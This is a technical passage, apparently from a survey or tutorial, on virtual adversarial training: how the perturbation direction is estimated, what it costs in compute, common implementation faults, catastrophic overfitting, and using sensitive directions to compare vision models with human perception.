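For p = 0.9 and s = 1, this gives 0.024, which matches the exact difference. At s = 0.1 the two divergences differ by only about 5%, and at p = 0.5 they are equal. The sign can matter a lot for confident predictions. In the small model with 98% confidence, a step of length 1 gives a divergence of 0.263 along −u and 0.041 along u.

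Kim and colleagues prove that for logistic regression, a short enough step toward the decision boundary always produces a larger divergence than an equal step in the opposite direction. They extend the result to two-class ReLU networks, but only in regions where following the gradient of the logit difference leads to the boundary. If a network's probabilities have small local fluctuations, the more sensitive direction may point away from the boundary.

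Their MNIST images illustrate the problem. They moved ten digits along the estimated direction, using one network trained with the VAT penalty and one trained without it. The results from the network trained with the penalty looked like mixtures of two digits, as expected near a boundary, while the others still looked like the original digits. Ten images are too few to establish that smoothing makes the local direction more informative about larger steps, but they are consistent with that idea.

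The remedy is to keep whichever of εd and −εd gives the larger D, as Shadow does by default. In the example above, at p = 0.9, a random sign gives on average 80% of the larger divergence. A random sign may harm training less than this suggests, because VAT draws a new starting vector each time it visits an example and so smooths the model's output in both directions over time.

Kim and colleagues say that choosing the sign improves VAT, but their comparisons don't isolate the effect of that choice, because their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), also creates artificial inputs near the decision boundary and trains the network to assign them to an extra class.

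| Data set | Labels | VAT accuracy | FAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 67.04% | 96.32% |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.64% | 98.89% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 1,000 | 93.17% | 95.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 85.13% | 85.31% |

The gain on MNIST with 20 labels is far too large to attribute to the sign without a separate test. On CIFAR-10, both changes together gained 0.18 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.13 that Miyato and colleagues reported for VAT. A fair test would compare two otherwise identical networks, one trained with a random sign and one with the better sign.

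### Checking an estimate on a given model

None of these experiments gives the share of λ₁ that a single step reaches in a trained network. It is easy to measure for a model with few classes:

1. For a sample of inputs, compute u and λ₁ exactly from the C × C matrix of label gradients. With many classes, run Lanczos iteration until its estimate of λ₁ stops rising.
2. Run power iteration with K = 1, 2 and 4 from several random starts, and record the cosine with u and the share of λ₁.
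3. Compute D at the training radius for each estimate and for u, with both signs.
4. Starting from the best of these perturbations, take several gradient steps on D, rescaling the perturbation to length ε after each one, and record the largest D.

A low cosine with a high share suggests that another direction changes the output nearly as much as the top one, which matters only if the aim is to interpret the direction. If the share rises steeply between K = 1 and K = 4, the gap between the top direction's effect and the next largest is moderate, and a second step may be worth the extra compute.

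If the gradient steps in the last stage find a much larger divergence than either εu or −εu produces, the curvature at x predicts the divergence poorly at that radius. More power steps won't help. The remedy is a smaller radius or a search that recomputes the gradient at the perturbed input, as TRADES does.

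## What each estimate costs

A second power step, or a search that recomputes the gradient at each new point, is worth using only if it improves the perturbation enough to justify the extra time. Most of that time is spent on passes through the network, so counting passes gives a first estimate of it.

### Counting passes

A forward pass multiplies each layer's input by the layer's weights. The backward pass does two multiplications of about the same size in each layer. One gives the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the backward pass then uses in the layer below, and the other gives the gradient with respect to the weights. A backward pass therefore takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and an ordinary training step, with one of each, takes about as much as three.

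The table applies this rule to one training step in which the loss and the penalty use the same examples, so one clean forward pass serves both. Memory is measured in sets of activations, the intermediate values that a forward pass stores for the backward pass. The last column covers only the search for the perturbation, because the loss always needs labels.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Multiple of ordinary cost | Memory | Labels for the search |
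|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 set | no search |
| Random perturbation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 set | no |
| Gradient sign | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 set | yes |
| VAT, K steps | K + 2 | K + 2 | K + 2 | 1 set | no |
| Ten-step gradient ascent on the label loss | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 set | yes |
| Exact curvature–vector products, K steps | K + 2 | K + 2 | K + 2 | 1 set, or about 2 | no |
| Full Jacobian, C classes | 2 | C + 2 | 8.7 for C = 10, 669 for C = 1,000 | 1 set plus the Jacobian | no |

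Gradient-sign training takes the same compute with or without the clean loss in the objective, because one backward pass gives both the clean loss's weight gradients and the input gradient. Training with ten steps of ascent on the output divergence, as in TRADES, takes 12 times the compute of an ordinary training step instead of 11, because the clean loss needs its own backward pass.

Computing the product Jd exactly takes no more computation than finite differences if the program uses forward mode and the stored clean activations. Library functions often recompute the ordinary values alongside the derivatives, which adds a forward pass per product. Differentiating the gradient calculation takes one extra backward pass for the whole search and roughly doubles activation memory, because the program must keep a record of the first gradient.

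Miyato and colleagues say that the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation. They write that Gu and Rigazio's earlier deep contractive network avoided computing it by penalising the Jacobian between each pair of adjacent layers, but did not reduce test error much. For an ImageNet image, the full matrix takes 602 megabytes at four bytes per entry. For a CIFAR-10 image, it takes 0.12 megabytes and ten backward passes, which without weight gradients require the same computation as five power steps. With ten classes, anyone considering five or more steps might as well compute u exactly.

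A random perturbation takes little computation, but averaging many of them is inefficient. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations per update, because the gradient of the random penalty was up to three times as noisy as that of VAT. This takes ten times as many passes as an ordinary step, but it still gave worse results than VAT with one power step, which takes three times as many.

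The entries of "one set" apply when the program backpropagates the loss before it starts on the perturbation or, for exact products, straight after the search. Adding the penalty to the loss and backpropagating once is simpler to write, but it keeps the clean and perturbed activations in memory at the same time. VAT also has to store the clean probabilities, which are only ten numbers per image on CIFAR-10. For a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, they take about 0.8 gigabytes for a batch of eight 512-token texts.

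The rule that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes is rough for operations without weights. Activation functions and normalisation do little arithmetic, so their time depends mostly on how fast the hardware moves data. Attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so the backward pass through these multiplications takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, even when the program skips weight gradients. Some programs save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later, which adds about one forward pass to each backward pass. Data loading and weight updates happen once per step, however many passes the step contains.

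### The published figures

In 2015, Miyato and colleagues wrote that computing the penalty's gradient takes "no more than three pairs" of forward and backward passes. In 2017 they gave the figure as two pairs for the same calculation. With one power step, the calculation takes one pair of passes at the probe and another at the finished perturbation. The total is two pairs if the clean probabilities are already available from the loss. For unlabelled examples they are not, so the 2015 paper adds a clean forward pass and rounds three forward and two backward passes up to three pairs.

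The 2017 paper's method uses K + 2 backpropagations for the whole objective: K for the search, one for the penalty and one for the loss. With K = 1 there are three, which is the basis for the claim that the method needs at most three times the computation of ordinary training. The claim assumes that the loss and the penalty use the same examples and share the clean forward pass, and that the program treats the perturbation as a constant when it differentiates the penalty. Differentiating through the search as well would take more computation, and when Miyato and colleagues tried it in 2015, it made the regularisation less effective.

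Their own semi-supervised experiments don't satisfy the first assumption. On MNIST, each update used 64 labelled images for the loss and a separate batch of 256 images, labelled and unlabelled, for the penalty. In units of one forward pass on one image, the loss takes 3 × 64 = 192. The penalty takes 7 × 256 = 1,792, for one clean forward pass and two full pairs per image. The total of 1,984 is 10.3 times the computation for the labelled step alone. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 runs used batches of 32 and 128, which give the same ratio.

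The tenfold increase in compute per update applies when the alternative is training on the labelled images alone. If all 320 images had labels, an ordinary training step on them would take 960 units, and the VAT step takes only 2.1 times as much. The number of updates can also matter more than the compute each one takes. Miyato and colleagues planned 48,000 updates for CIFAR-10, found that the models had not converged, and reported results after 200,000.

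### Ways to cut the cost

The next table starts from one-step VAT with no savings, using the same examples for the loss and the penalty. The last three rows are alternatives, each applied on top of the first two savings.

| Version of one-step VAT | Multiple of ordinary cost |
|---|---|
| Separate clean forward passes, all gradients computed | 3.33 |
| Shared clean forward pass | 3.00 |
| No weight gradients during the search | 2.67 |
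| Penalty on a quarter of the batch | 1.42 |
| Perturbation before the last quarter of the layers | 1.42 |
| Search gradient reused from the previous update | 2.00 |

Sharing the clean forward pass rules out a separate, larger batch for the penalty.

The search needs only the gradient with respect to the perturbation. Skipping the weight gradients halves the computation of a backward pass through most layers and leaves the perturbation's direction unchanged. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts operations the same way for language models. With N weights and T tokens, it counts 2NT operations for a forward pass, 6NT for a full training pass and 2NT for a backward pass to the input alone. The saving grows with the number of steps. Four-step VAT falls from 6 times the computation of an ordinary training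 step to 4.7 times, and ten-step ascent on the label loss falls from 11 times to 7.7. In PyTorch, requesting the gradient with respect to the perturbation only gives this saving. A plain backward call also computes weight gradients and adds them to those of the loss, which wastes time and corrupts the update unless the program clears them.

Penalising only a fraction f of the batch multiplies the extra compute by f. The penalty's coefficient then has to rise by a factor of 1/f to keep the same average strength, and its gradient becomes noisier. With a random quarter of the examples, the gradient's standard deviation roughly doubles. Applying the penalty to the full batch at every fourth update takes the same average compute, but the weights move for three updates without the penalty. Choosing the examples with the least confident predictions, rather than a random subset, would leave out confident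 ones that are sensitive to longer steps.

Perturbing a hidden layer saves time because the layers below it give the same output in every pass. If a fraction ρ of the network lies above the perturbation, one-step VAT takes (3 + 5ρ)/3 times as much compute as an ordinary step. This assumes that the program adds the gradients of the loss and the penalty where the perturbation enters, then sends their sum through the lower layers in a single backward pass. However, the search finds the most sensitive direction for the hidden state, and there may be no small input change that moves the hidden state that way. In the search by He and colleagues, the backward pass stops at the perturbed layer, but they still count a full forward pass for each step. Storing the hidden state would avoid recomputing the lower layers.

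Perturbing an internal representation can also require more computation. In *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) perturb the code that a generative model assigns to an image, then decode the result and pass it to the classifier. Each search step therefore runs forward and backward through both the decoder and the classifier, and the generative model has to be trained first. They accept the extra computation to get larger and more realistic changes to the image. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and no data augmentation, their better version had an error of 9.94%, compared with 16.92% for VAT under the same preprocessing.

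"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses each backward pass twice. The weight gradients update the model, and the input gradient updates the perturbation for the next update on the same batch. The method trains on each batch several times in a row and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data. A version for VAT would take about as much compute as random perturbation, because the penalty's backward pass would supply the next perturbation. That perturbation would always be one update out of date. Its gradient would be computed at the full radius, so the search would be gradient ascent on D instead of power iteration at x. Repeating a batch also makes successive updates less varied.

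He and colleagues search for the perturbation on a smaller copy of the network, then apply it to the full model. They make the copy by removing the 25% of neurons in the feed-forward blocks that matter least to the loss. This cuts the arithmetic per training step by about 20%. Combined with training only a small added module, it saves 29.6% on average, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness. The saving would be smaller for one-step VAT, where the search accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic, compared with about two-thirds in their eight-step method.

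### Measured times

Pass counts can overstate running time because some passes can run in parallel. A graphics processor with spare capacity can process a batch of 200 in little more time than a batch of 100, so testing nine random perturbations, or computing the gradients for ten classes, may take much less time than running the passes separately. Power steps can't be batched together this way because they have to run one after another.

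Kim and colleagues measured the time per epoch on CIFAR-10 relative to ordinary supervised training. VAT took 1.37 times as long, their own method FAT 2.09 times, and Bad GAN, which also trains an image generator, 3.20 times. The VAT figure is far below even the 2.67 predicted by counting passes with weight gradients skipped. If passes alone explained the difference, they would take up only about 22% of an ordinary step, and the rest would be work that VAT doesn't repeat. That seems low for a convolutional network, so the two epochs may also have covered different numbers of images. VAT can therefore take much less than three times as long in practice, but this measurement is a poor basis for predicting the time on another machine.

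Comparing time per epoch can also be misleading, because a method with slower epochs may need fewer of them. Kim and colleagues say that FAT needed about a seventh as many epochs as VAT to reach similar accuracy on MNIST. Since they found nearly the same ratios of time per epoch on other data sets, FAT would have finished in less than a quarter of VAT's training time, despite its slower epochs.

For large language models, recent work mostly measures the compute used by adversarial training or other penalties, so VAT's compute has to be estimated by counting operations. He et al. estimate that continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens, takes about (4k + 8)NT operations for k search steps when used with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. An ordinary LoRA step takes about 4NT operations, because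 the backward pass computes almost no weight gradients. Training with one search step therefore takes three times the ordinary compute, the same as the 2017 figure for VAT, and eight steps take ten times. Skipping weight gradients during the search saves no further compute, since LoRA already skips most of them.

They timed two ways of training Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, against perturbations of a hidden layer, using an H200 processor and eight search steps. Updating all the weights took 0.65 seconds and 25.4 gigabytes per training step. Training only a small module that corrects the hidden state took 0.44 seconds and 11.0 gigabytes. The second method uses less memory because frozen weights need no gradients or optimiser state.

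Training fewer weights doesn't always save time. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the following figures for adversarial training of ViT-B, an image transformer, on one RTX 4090 card.

| Weights trained | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.118 | 6.55 |
| LoRA matrices | 1.629 | 6.13 |
| A sparse subset | 1.114 | 5.58 |

LoRA took 46% longer than training all the weights, although it should have been the fastest based on its pass count. A likely reason is that its added matrices require many small multiplications, which use the hardware inefficiently. The sparse method saved no time because it still computed every gradient.

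Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) use a penalty closer to VAT in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They perturb the image and text representations and penalise the change in the output distribution. They estimate that one search step requires about 66% more arithmetic, but this leaves out the backward pass that finds the perturbation, which would add about another third of an ordinary training step. The measured increase in training time was still smaller than their estimate, at 2.5 hours for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

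*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses the KL divergence differently, to penalize a model for moving away from a fixed reference model during fine-tuning. The penalty did not make training take longer, although the reference model's forward pass should add a third to the arithmetic. Peak memory doubled because the reference model has to stay loaded. VAT doesn't need this extra memory because it computes the clean and perturbed outputs with the same weights.

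According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), regularisation methods, including VAT and Jacobian penalties, usually take less compute than adversarial training but may protect less well against targeted attacks. The compute comparison holds for adversarial training with several search steps. But when every example has a label, single-step gradient-sign training takes twice the compute of ordinary training, while VAT takes nearly three times.

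## Using the estimate in a training loop

VAT adds one penalty to the ordinary training loss. Each update has seven steps:

1. Compute the cross-entropy loss on a batch of labelled inputs.
2. Take a batch of inputs for the penalty, with or without labels. Compute the model's probabilities p for each input x and store them as constants.
3. Draw a random unit vector d for each input.
4. Compute the probabilities at x + ξd and the gradient of their divergence from p with respect to the perturbation. Scale this gradient to unit length and let it replace d. Do this K times, usually once.
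5. Set r = εd and store it as a constant.
6. Compute the probabilities at x + r and average the divergence D(r) over the batch.
7. Multiply this average by a weight α, add it to the loss from step 1, differentiate the total with respect to the model's weights, and update them.

The algorithm printed by Miyato and colleagues in 2017 omits the factor ε in step 5, so a program copied from it would always use a perturbation of length one, whatever the value of ε. The formula in their text and the pseudocode by Osada and colleagues both include the factor. The released code sets ε to 10 for CIFAR-10 without augmentation. With a perturbation of length one instead, the penalty would be only about a hundredth of the intended size in the quadratic approximation.

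### The gradients that VAT leaves out

Both p and r depend on the weights, but steps 2 and 5 treat them as constants. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues also tried differentiating r. Its derivative changed erratically with the weights, and leaving it out gave better results on new data and a smoother model. In 2017 they added that this derivative makes the penalty's gradient noisier.

The derivative is probably erratic because an eigenvector can turn a long way when its matrix barely changes. Suppose H = diag(1.00, 0.98) and an update raises both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01. The dominant direction turns by 22.5°, but λ₁ rises by only 0.4%. The closer the top two eigenvalues are, the faster u turns, and VAT may bring them closer.

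If r exactly maximises D within the radius, leaving out the derivative of r doesn't change the penalty's gradient, because a small allowed change in r has no first-order effect on D at a maximum. One power step only approximates the maximiser, so the term VAT drops isn't quite zero.

Holding p fixed improved the 2015 results further. The penalty then pulls the perturbed output towards the clean one, but not the reverse. Holding p fixed also makes each update depend on the sign of r. In the earlier two-class example, with a probability of 0.9 and a step that moves the logit difference by one, the gradient of D with respect to the logit difference is −0.13 for a step towards the decision boundary and 0.06 for a step away, so the two updates change the logit difference in opposite directions.

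With random signs, most of this cancels, and the average gradient is about −0.036. Miyato and colleagues state that the penalty's gradient approaches that of ½ε²λ₁ as K grows, but with p held fixed, this is true only of the average over both signs. The average is still negative, so training raises the model's confidence, which lowers λ₁ without making the logits less sensitive. Always choosing the sign with the larger divergence, as some programs do, would make this push toward higher confidence nearly four times as strong in the example.

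### Choosing the radius and the weight

For a small radius, the largest divergence is about ½ε²λ₁, so VAT adds the average of ½αε²λ₁ to the loss. This term depends on α and ε only through the product αε², so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Miyato and colleagues therefore set α to 1 in all their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε.

ε and α are interchangeable only while D is quadratic. In the small model, doubling the radius from 1 to 2 raises the divergence along u from 0.855 to 2.309, a factor of 2.7 instead of the 4 that a quadratic would give. At the radii that work best on images, ε also determines which inputs the penalty affects, while α does not. Miyato and colleagues recommend tuning ε first, and searching over both if ε is large.

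Random perturbation training (RPT) instead penalises the average curvature over all directions, so its penalty is ½αε²(λ₁ + … + λ_I)/I. It penalises all the sensitive directions at once, but very weakly at a given radius. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, if nine eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, a random perturbation must be about nine times as long as εu to give the same penalty. The 2017 experiments accordingly searched radii up to 50 for RPT and up to 5 for VAT.

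Good values of ε don't transfer between set-ups, because they depend on the scale of the input. According to Osada and colleagues, the released VAT code uses 2.5 for SVHN and 10 for CIFAR-10, or 3.5 and 8 with data augmentation. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Suzuki and Sato, 2020) used 1 and 6 with a different network and preprocessing.

They also raised ε gradually during training. Step 5 gives a perturbation of length exactly ε, so VAT with a fixed radius compares the clean output only with outputs on the surface of a ball around x. With a growing radius, the penalty also covers points inside the ball. Their schedule multiplies the final radius by exp(−5(1 − t)²), where t runs from 0 to 1. The radius starts below 1% of its final value and reaches 29% at t = ½.

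### Where to perturb

Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so VAT for text perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. If the embeddings are trained along with the model, the penalty can shrink just because they all grow longer, which makes ε small in comparison. Rescaling them to a fixed variance prevents this. A single radius for the whole text also means smaller changes per token in longer texts. The typical change per token in a 512-token text is a quarter of that in a 32-token one.

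Osada and colleagues use VAT to perturb a generative model's code for an image. The curvature matrix for the code is then GᵀHG, where G is the Jacobian of the decoder. Its dominant direction tends towards changes that the decoder amplifies, and a fixed radius in the code gives changes of varying size in the image. With Glow, a generator that reconstructs images exactly, they got an error of 9.94% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. A variational autoencoder, which reconstructs images only approximately, gave 13.90%. With data augmentation, the autoencoder's error was 14.64%, worse than the 11.36% reported for VAT.

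Osada and colleagues blame the autoencoder's blurry reconstructions. Their formula may be a second cause, because it compares the output on the original image with the output on the decoded one, and with an autoencoder these differ even when the perturbation r is zero. The divergence then generally has a non-zero gradient there, and with a probe length of 10⁻⁶ this gradient outweighs the curvature term. Comparing the perturbed image with the unperturbed reconstruction would remove this second problem, although the images would still be blurry.

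The perturbation can also change the settings of an image transformation. Suzuki and Sato search for the rotation, stretch or local distortion that changes the output most. The divergence is zero and has zero gradient when the transformation leaves the image unchanged, so the same power iteration works. VAT is the special case in which the transformation adds r to the image. An affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, scale and shear the image, has only six settings, so six curvature–vector products are enough to compute its 6 × 6 curvature matrix exactly.

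Other measures of change can replace the KL divergence, provided they have a smooth minimum at r = 0. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (Kreyssig and Woodland, 2020) uses cosine distance to train a network that turns a recording into a vector identifying the speaker. The unlabelled recordings could come from speakers missing from the labelled set, so probabilities over the labelled speakers would have meant little. The penalty is half of one minus the cosine between the vectors for the clean and perturbed inputs. To second order, this replaces H with ½JᵀJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the vector scaled to unit length.

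One power step made this distance up to 10,000 times larger than the random start did, and further steps barely changed the direction. The large factor is plausible because an input window has 6,390 values and the vector has only 32. With a radius of 13 and a weight of 0.4, the method lowered the speaker verification error rate by 11.1% relative to training on the labelled recordings alone. Labelling the remaining recordings would have lowered it by about three times as much.

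### What VAT achieved

The table gives test errors, in percent, from the 2017 experiments of Miyato and colleagues. The network is the same within each row but differs between rows.

| Data set | Labels | No perturbation | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | not reported | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | not reported | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
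| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | not reported | 18.56 | 14.87 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | not reported | 8.41 | 6.83 |

VAT's advantage over random directions is generally larger when labels are scarce. The row for MNIST with 1,000 labels is weak evidence, because the RPT results had a standard deviation of 0.54 over three runs.

With all the MNIST labels, training on gradient-sign perturbations gave a test error of 0.79%, training on the rescaled label gradient gave 0.71%, and VAT gave 0.64%. Changing the norm therefore helped about as much as replacing the label gradient with VAT's direction. VAT's advantage over the rescaled label gradient is probably real, since each figure is a mean over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 points or less. But it amounts to seven of the 10,000 test images, which is a small reason to prefer VAT when every example has a label.

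VAT's less noisy gradient can't be the whole reason it beats RPT. In the MNIST test, averaging over nine random perturbations made RPT's gradient no noisier than VAT's at the start of training, yet RPT did worse even with its best weight, α = 7. The test somewhat disadvantaged RPT, however, because both methods used a radius of 2, which was the best value for VAT, and random perturbations may need a much larger one.

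On the larger of the two networks, adding a second penalty, on the entropy of the predictions, lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 14.18% to 13.15% and the SVHN error from 5.77% to 4.28%. This penalty encourages confident predictions, which moves the decision boundary away from the data.

By 2020, other methods had beaten all the CIFAR-10 scores with 4,000 labels. With augmentation, Osada and colleagues reported an error of 7.34% for their method, compared with 10.55% for VAT plus the entropy penalty. They also pointed to stronger image augmentations as effective perturbations for the same kind of penalty. These augmentations keep an image realistic, whereas VAT at its best radius visibly corrupts it.

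Researchers still use VAT's perturbation where such augmentations are hard to design. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one power step to create difficult variants of radio signals. With one labelled example per class, the full system gained 6.27% in accuracy over earlier methods, but it also has a new network and physical features, so the perturbation accounts for only part of the gain. *CPDA* (2026) adds the VAT penalty when adapting a time-series classifier to data from a new source, to limit the damage from wrong provisional labels.

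In reinforcement learning, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) penalises the change in an agent's action probabilities when its observation changes slightly. One power step estimated the largest KL divergence better than ten steps of noisy gradient ascent. The training schedule starts with a very small radius, which makes the ascent steps very small, so better-tuned steps might narrow the gap between the two methods.

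### Faults that training can hide

A VAT implementation with bugs may still lower the test error, because almost any penalty on changes in the output smooths the model a little. The bugs below are easier to find by checking the perturbations than by watching the loss.

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and perturbed passes use different random settings | D is above zero at r = 0, and the estimate hardly depends on d | Gradients at ξd and −ξd should point in nearly opposite directions |
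| Near-certain predictions | Zero gradients, or perturbations shorter than ε | Log the length of r and the highest probability for each example |
| ε too large | Accuracy on clean validation data falls as ε rises | View perturbed inputs and see whether a person can still name the class |
| ε missing from the code | Changing ε has no effect | Compare the length of r with ε |

Dropout is the most common source of the first fault. It switches off a random set of units, called a mask, on every pass. If the clean and perturbed passes use different masks, the gradient at the probe is g₀ + ξHd, where g₀ is the gradient due to the difference in masks alone. g₀ can be much larger than the curvature term, ξHd.

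In the small model, suppose the second mask changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and leaves J unchanged. Then g₀ is (0, 0.1), which lies along the less sensitive input. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and ξ = 0.01, the result is 83° from u, compared with 16° without the fault. More power steps don't help, because g₀ is present in every step.

Mismatched dropout masks can go unnoticed in VAT because penalising the difference between two masks' outputs is itself a working training method. *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* applies this penalty to an unperturbed input, choosing the second mask to make the divergence large. On MNIST with 1,000 labels, its method reached an error of 0.99%, against 1.35% for VAT. A VAT program with mismatched masks gets some of this benefit, so a good test error doesn't show that its perturbations are right. Reusing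 the same mask in every pass of the penalty, or switching dropout off for all of them, fixes the fault.

Batch normalisation causes the same fault when the passes normalise with different statistics. This happens if the clean pass uses long-run averages and the perturbed pass uses the current batch's statistics, or if the clean batch also contains labelled images that the perturbed batch lacks. All the penalty's passes should use the same images and the same mode, and the search passes shouldn't update the long-run averages. The program should also apply any random augmentation once per image, before the clean pass. Miyato and colleagues used dropout and batch normalisation in their image networks, and for MNIST with few labels they also added Gaussian noise to the hidden units, but they don't discuss whether the passes shared this randomness.

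Near-certain predictions make H very small. Once the unlikely classes' total probability falls below about 10⁻⁸, the likely class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed gradient may be zero or mostly rounding error. The entropy penalty makes such predictions more common. Exact curvature–vector products or a longer probe often recover the direction. Dividing the logits by a constant during the search also restores the gradient, but the search then finds the direction that most changes the softened output, which may differ from u.

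A penalty close to zero isn't always a fault, however. In their 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues also found it near zero at the start of training, because an untrained network gives almost the same output for every input. Logging the highest predicted probability separates this case, where it is low, from near-certain predictions, where it is close to 1.

If the radius ε is too large, the perturbation can turn an input into a real example of another class, and the penalty then trains the model to give the wrong answer. Suzuki and Sato demonstrate the problem on two interlocking half-moons of points. With a small radius, VAT's decision boundary cut through one of the moons, while a larger radius pushed points across the true boundary and prevented VAT from smoothing the output consistently. No single radius suited this data, because points within a moon can be much further apart than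 the two moons are from each other.

Zhao and colleagues call this change of true class semantic drift, and add a penalty that pulls the perturbed signal's representation back towards the clean one. The penalty keeps the representation stable, but it can't correct a perturbation that has really changed the signal's class, and would only train the network more firmly to ignore the change. Using a smaller radius addresses the problem more directly.

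### Sudden collapse in gradient-sign training

Single-step gradient-sign training has its own failure mode, called catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues report that within a few epochs, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to 0% while accuracy under the single-step attack rises quickly. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reports that accuracy on clean inputs stays high. Training programs usually report only clean and single-step accuracy, so the failure doesn't show up in their output.

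The collapse is possible because gradient-sign training checks the loss at only one point near each input. The method relies on the loss being nearly linear out to the radius, but training can curve the loss so that the gradient at x leads to a harmless point while other points within the radius still cause errors. Andriushchenko and Flammarion connected the collapse to this nonlinearity in 2020 and proposed a penalty that keeps gradients at nearby points aligned.

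*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. On this account, the network overfits to the perturbation, which acts as the trigger. With two classes, this could happen because the gradient-sign perturbation has one sign for the first label and the opposite sign for the second, so the network can infer the correct label from the perturbation without becoming more robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that doesn't show up in the training loss.

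Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting the gradient-sign step from a random point can prevent the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues list later remedies, including larger random starts, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations. Another remedy, ZeroGrad, needs no extra computation, according to *FastAT Benchmark*.

It is not known whether VAT can collapse in the same way. Its random start should protect it from the trigger mechanism, because εu and −εu are equally likely, so with two classes the perturbation carries no information about the label. Choosing the sign with the larger divergence weakens this protection. That perturbation usually points towards the decision boundary, so its sign indicates which class the model predicted for the original input, and the penalty rewards the model for giving the same prediction on the perturbed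 input.

VAT does share the other weakness, because it also computes a direction near x and then checks the output at only one point on the radius. With two classes, every random start gives the same line, so new starts add little variety. The network's output could in principle stay steady at both ends of that line and change sharply elsewhere.

On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues found that their VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes than an ordinary one on images with perturbations of length about 1. This doesn't rule out collapse, because the perturbations were of the same kind that VAT uses in training, and a collapsed network also does well against its own training attack. A better test would run ten or more steps of gradient ascent on D every few epochs, from several random starts, and compare the largest divergence found with the divergence from a single power step. If the largest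 divergence grows while the single-step divergence stays small, the network has learned to resist VAT's own perturbations without becoming smooth throughout the radius.

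## Reading the direction as information about a model

Virtual adversarial training discards its perturbation after each update, but someone who wants to understand a trained model keeps the direction and tries to interpret it. In that work, the perturbed vector is often an internal activation of a language model instead of an image. The mathematics is the same, except that J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to that activation.

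### Testing a vision model's directions on people

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) used sensitive directions to test whether image networks respond to the same changes as people do. They treated one layer's responses as the output and assumed equal Gaussian noise on each response. The curvature matrix is then JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of those responses, so the method needs neither a softmax nor labels.

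Power iteration from white noise gave the most sensitive direction. Subtracting λ₁ from every diagonal entry of the matrix and iterating again gave the least sensitive one, because the subtraction turns each eigenvalue λ_i into λ_i − λ₁, which is largest in absolute value where λ_i is smallest. In the paper's theory, the smallest detectable distortion along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is at least a constant times 1/√λ. If people's thresholds follow this bound, a distortion along a direction with a hundred times the eigenvalue should become visible at a tenth of the amplitude.

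They computed both distortions for six photographs. In each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the more distorted one. They used 120 trials per distortion to estimate the amplitude at which the observer chose correctly 75% of the time. A model does well on this test if people need a much larger amplitude to detect the distortion it is least sensitive to than the one it is most sensitive to.

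In a test with ten observers, the early layers of VGG16, an object-recognition network, matched human sensitivity to distortions better than the deeper layers. The distortions a layer was most sensitive to became easier for people to see with depth, but the ones it was least sensitive to generally did too. The deeper layers therefore barely respond to some changes that people notice.

A second experiment, with 19 observers, compared models trained to predict human ratings of image quality. On held-out images, the predictions of a generic network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, and those of a 12-parameter model of the early visual system had 0.82. In the distortion test, which used the extreme directions, the early-vision model did far better than the generic network, a difference the held-out ratings had not shown. The generic network even did somewhat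 worse than the early layers of VGG16.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the test compares only the extreme eigenvectors, so it can't separate two models that differ only in the others. The least sensitive direction can also be arbitrary. The deepest VGG16 layer in the experiment has fewer responses than the image has pixels, so many directions have exactly zero curvature. The second iteration then converges to the projection of its random starting vector onto the space of those directions, and a different start would give a different image.

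### Finding the tokens that matter to a prediction

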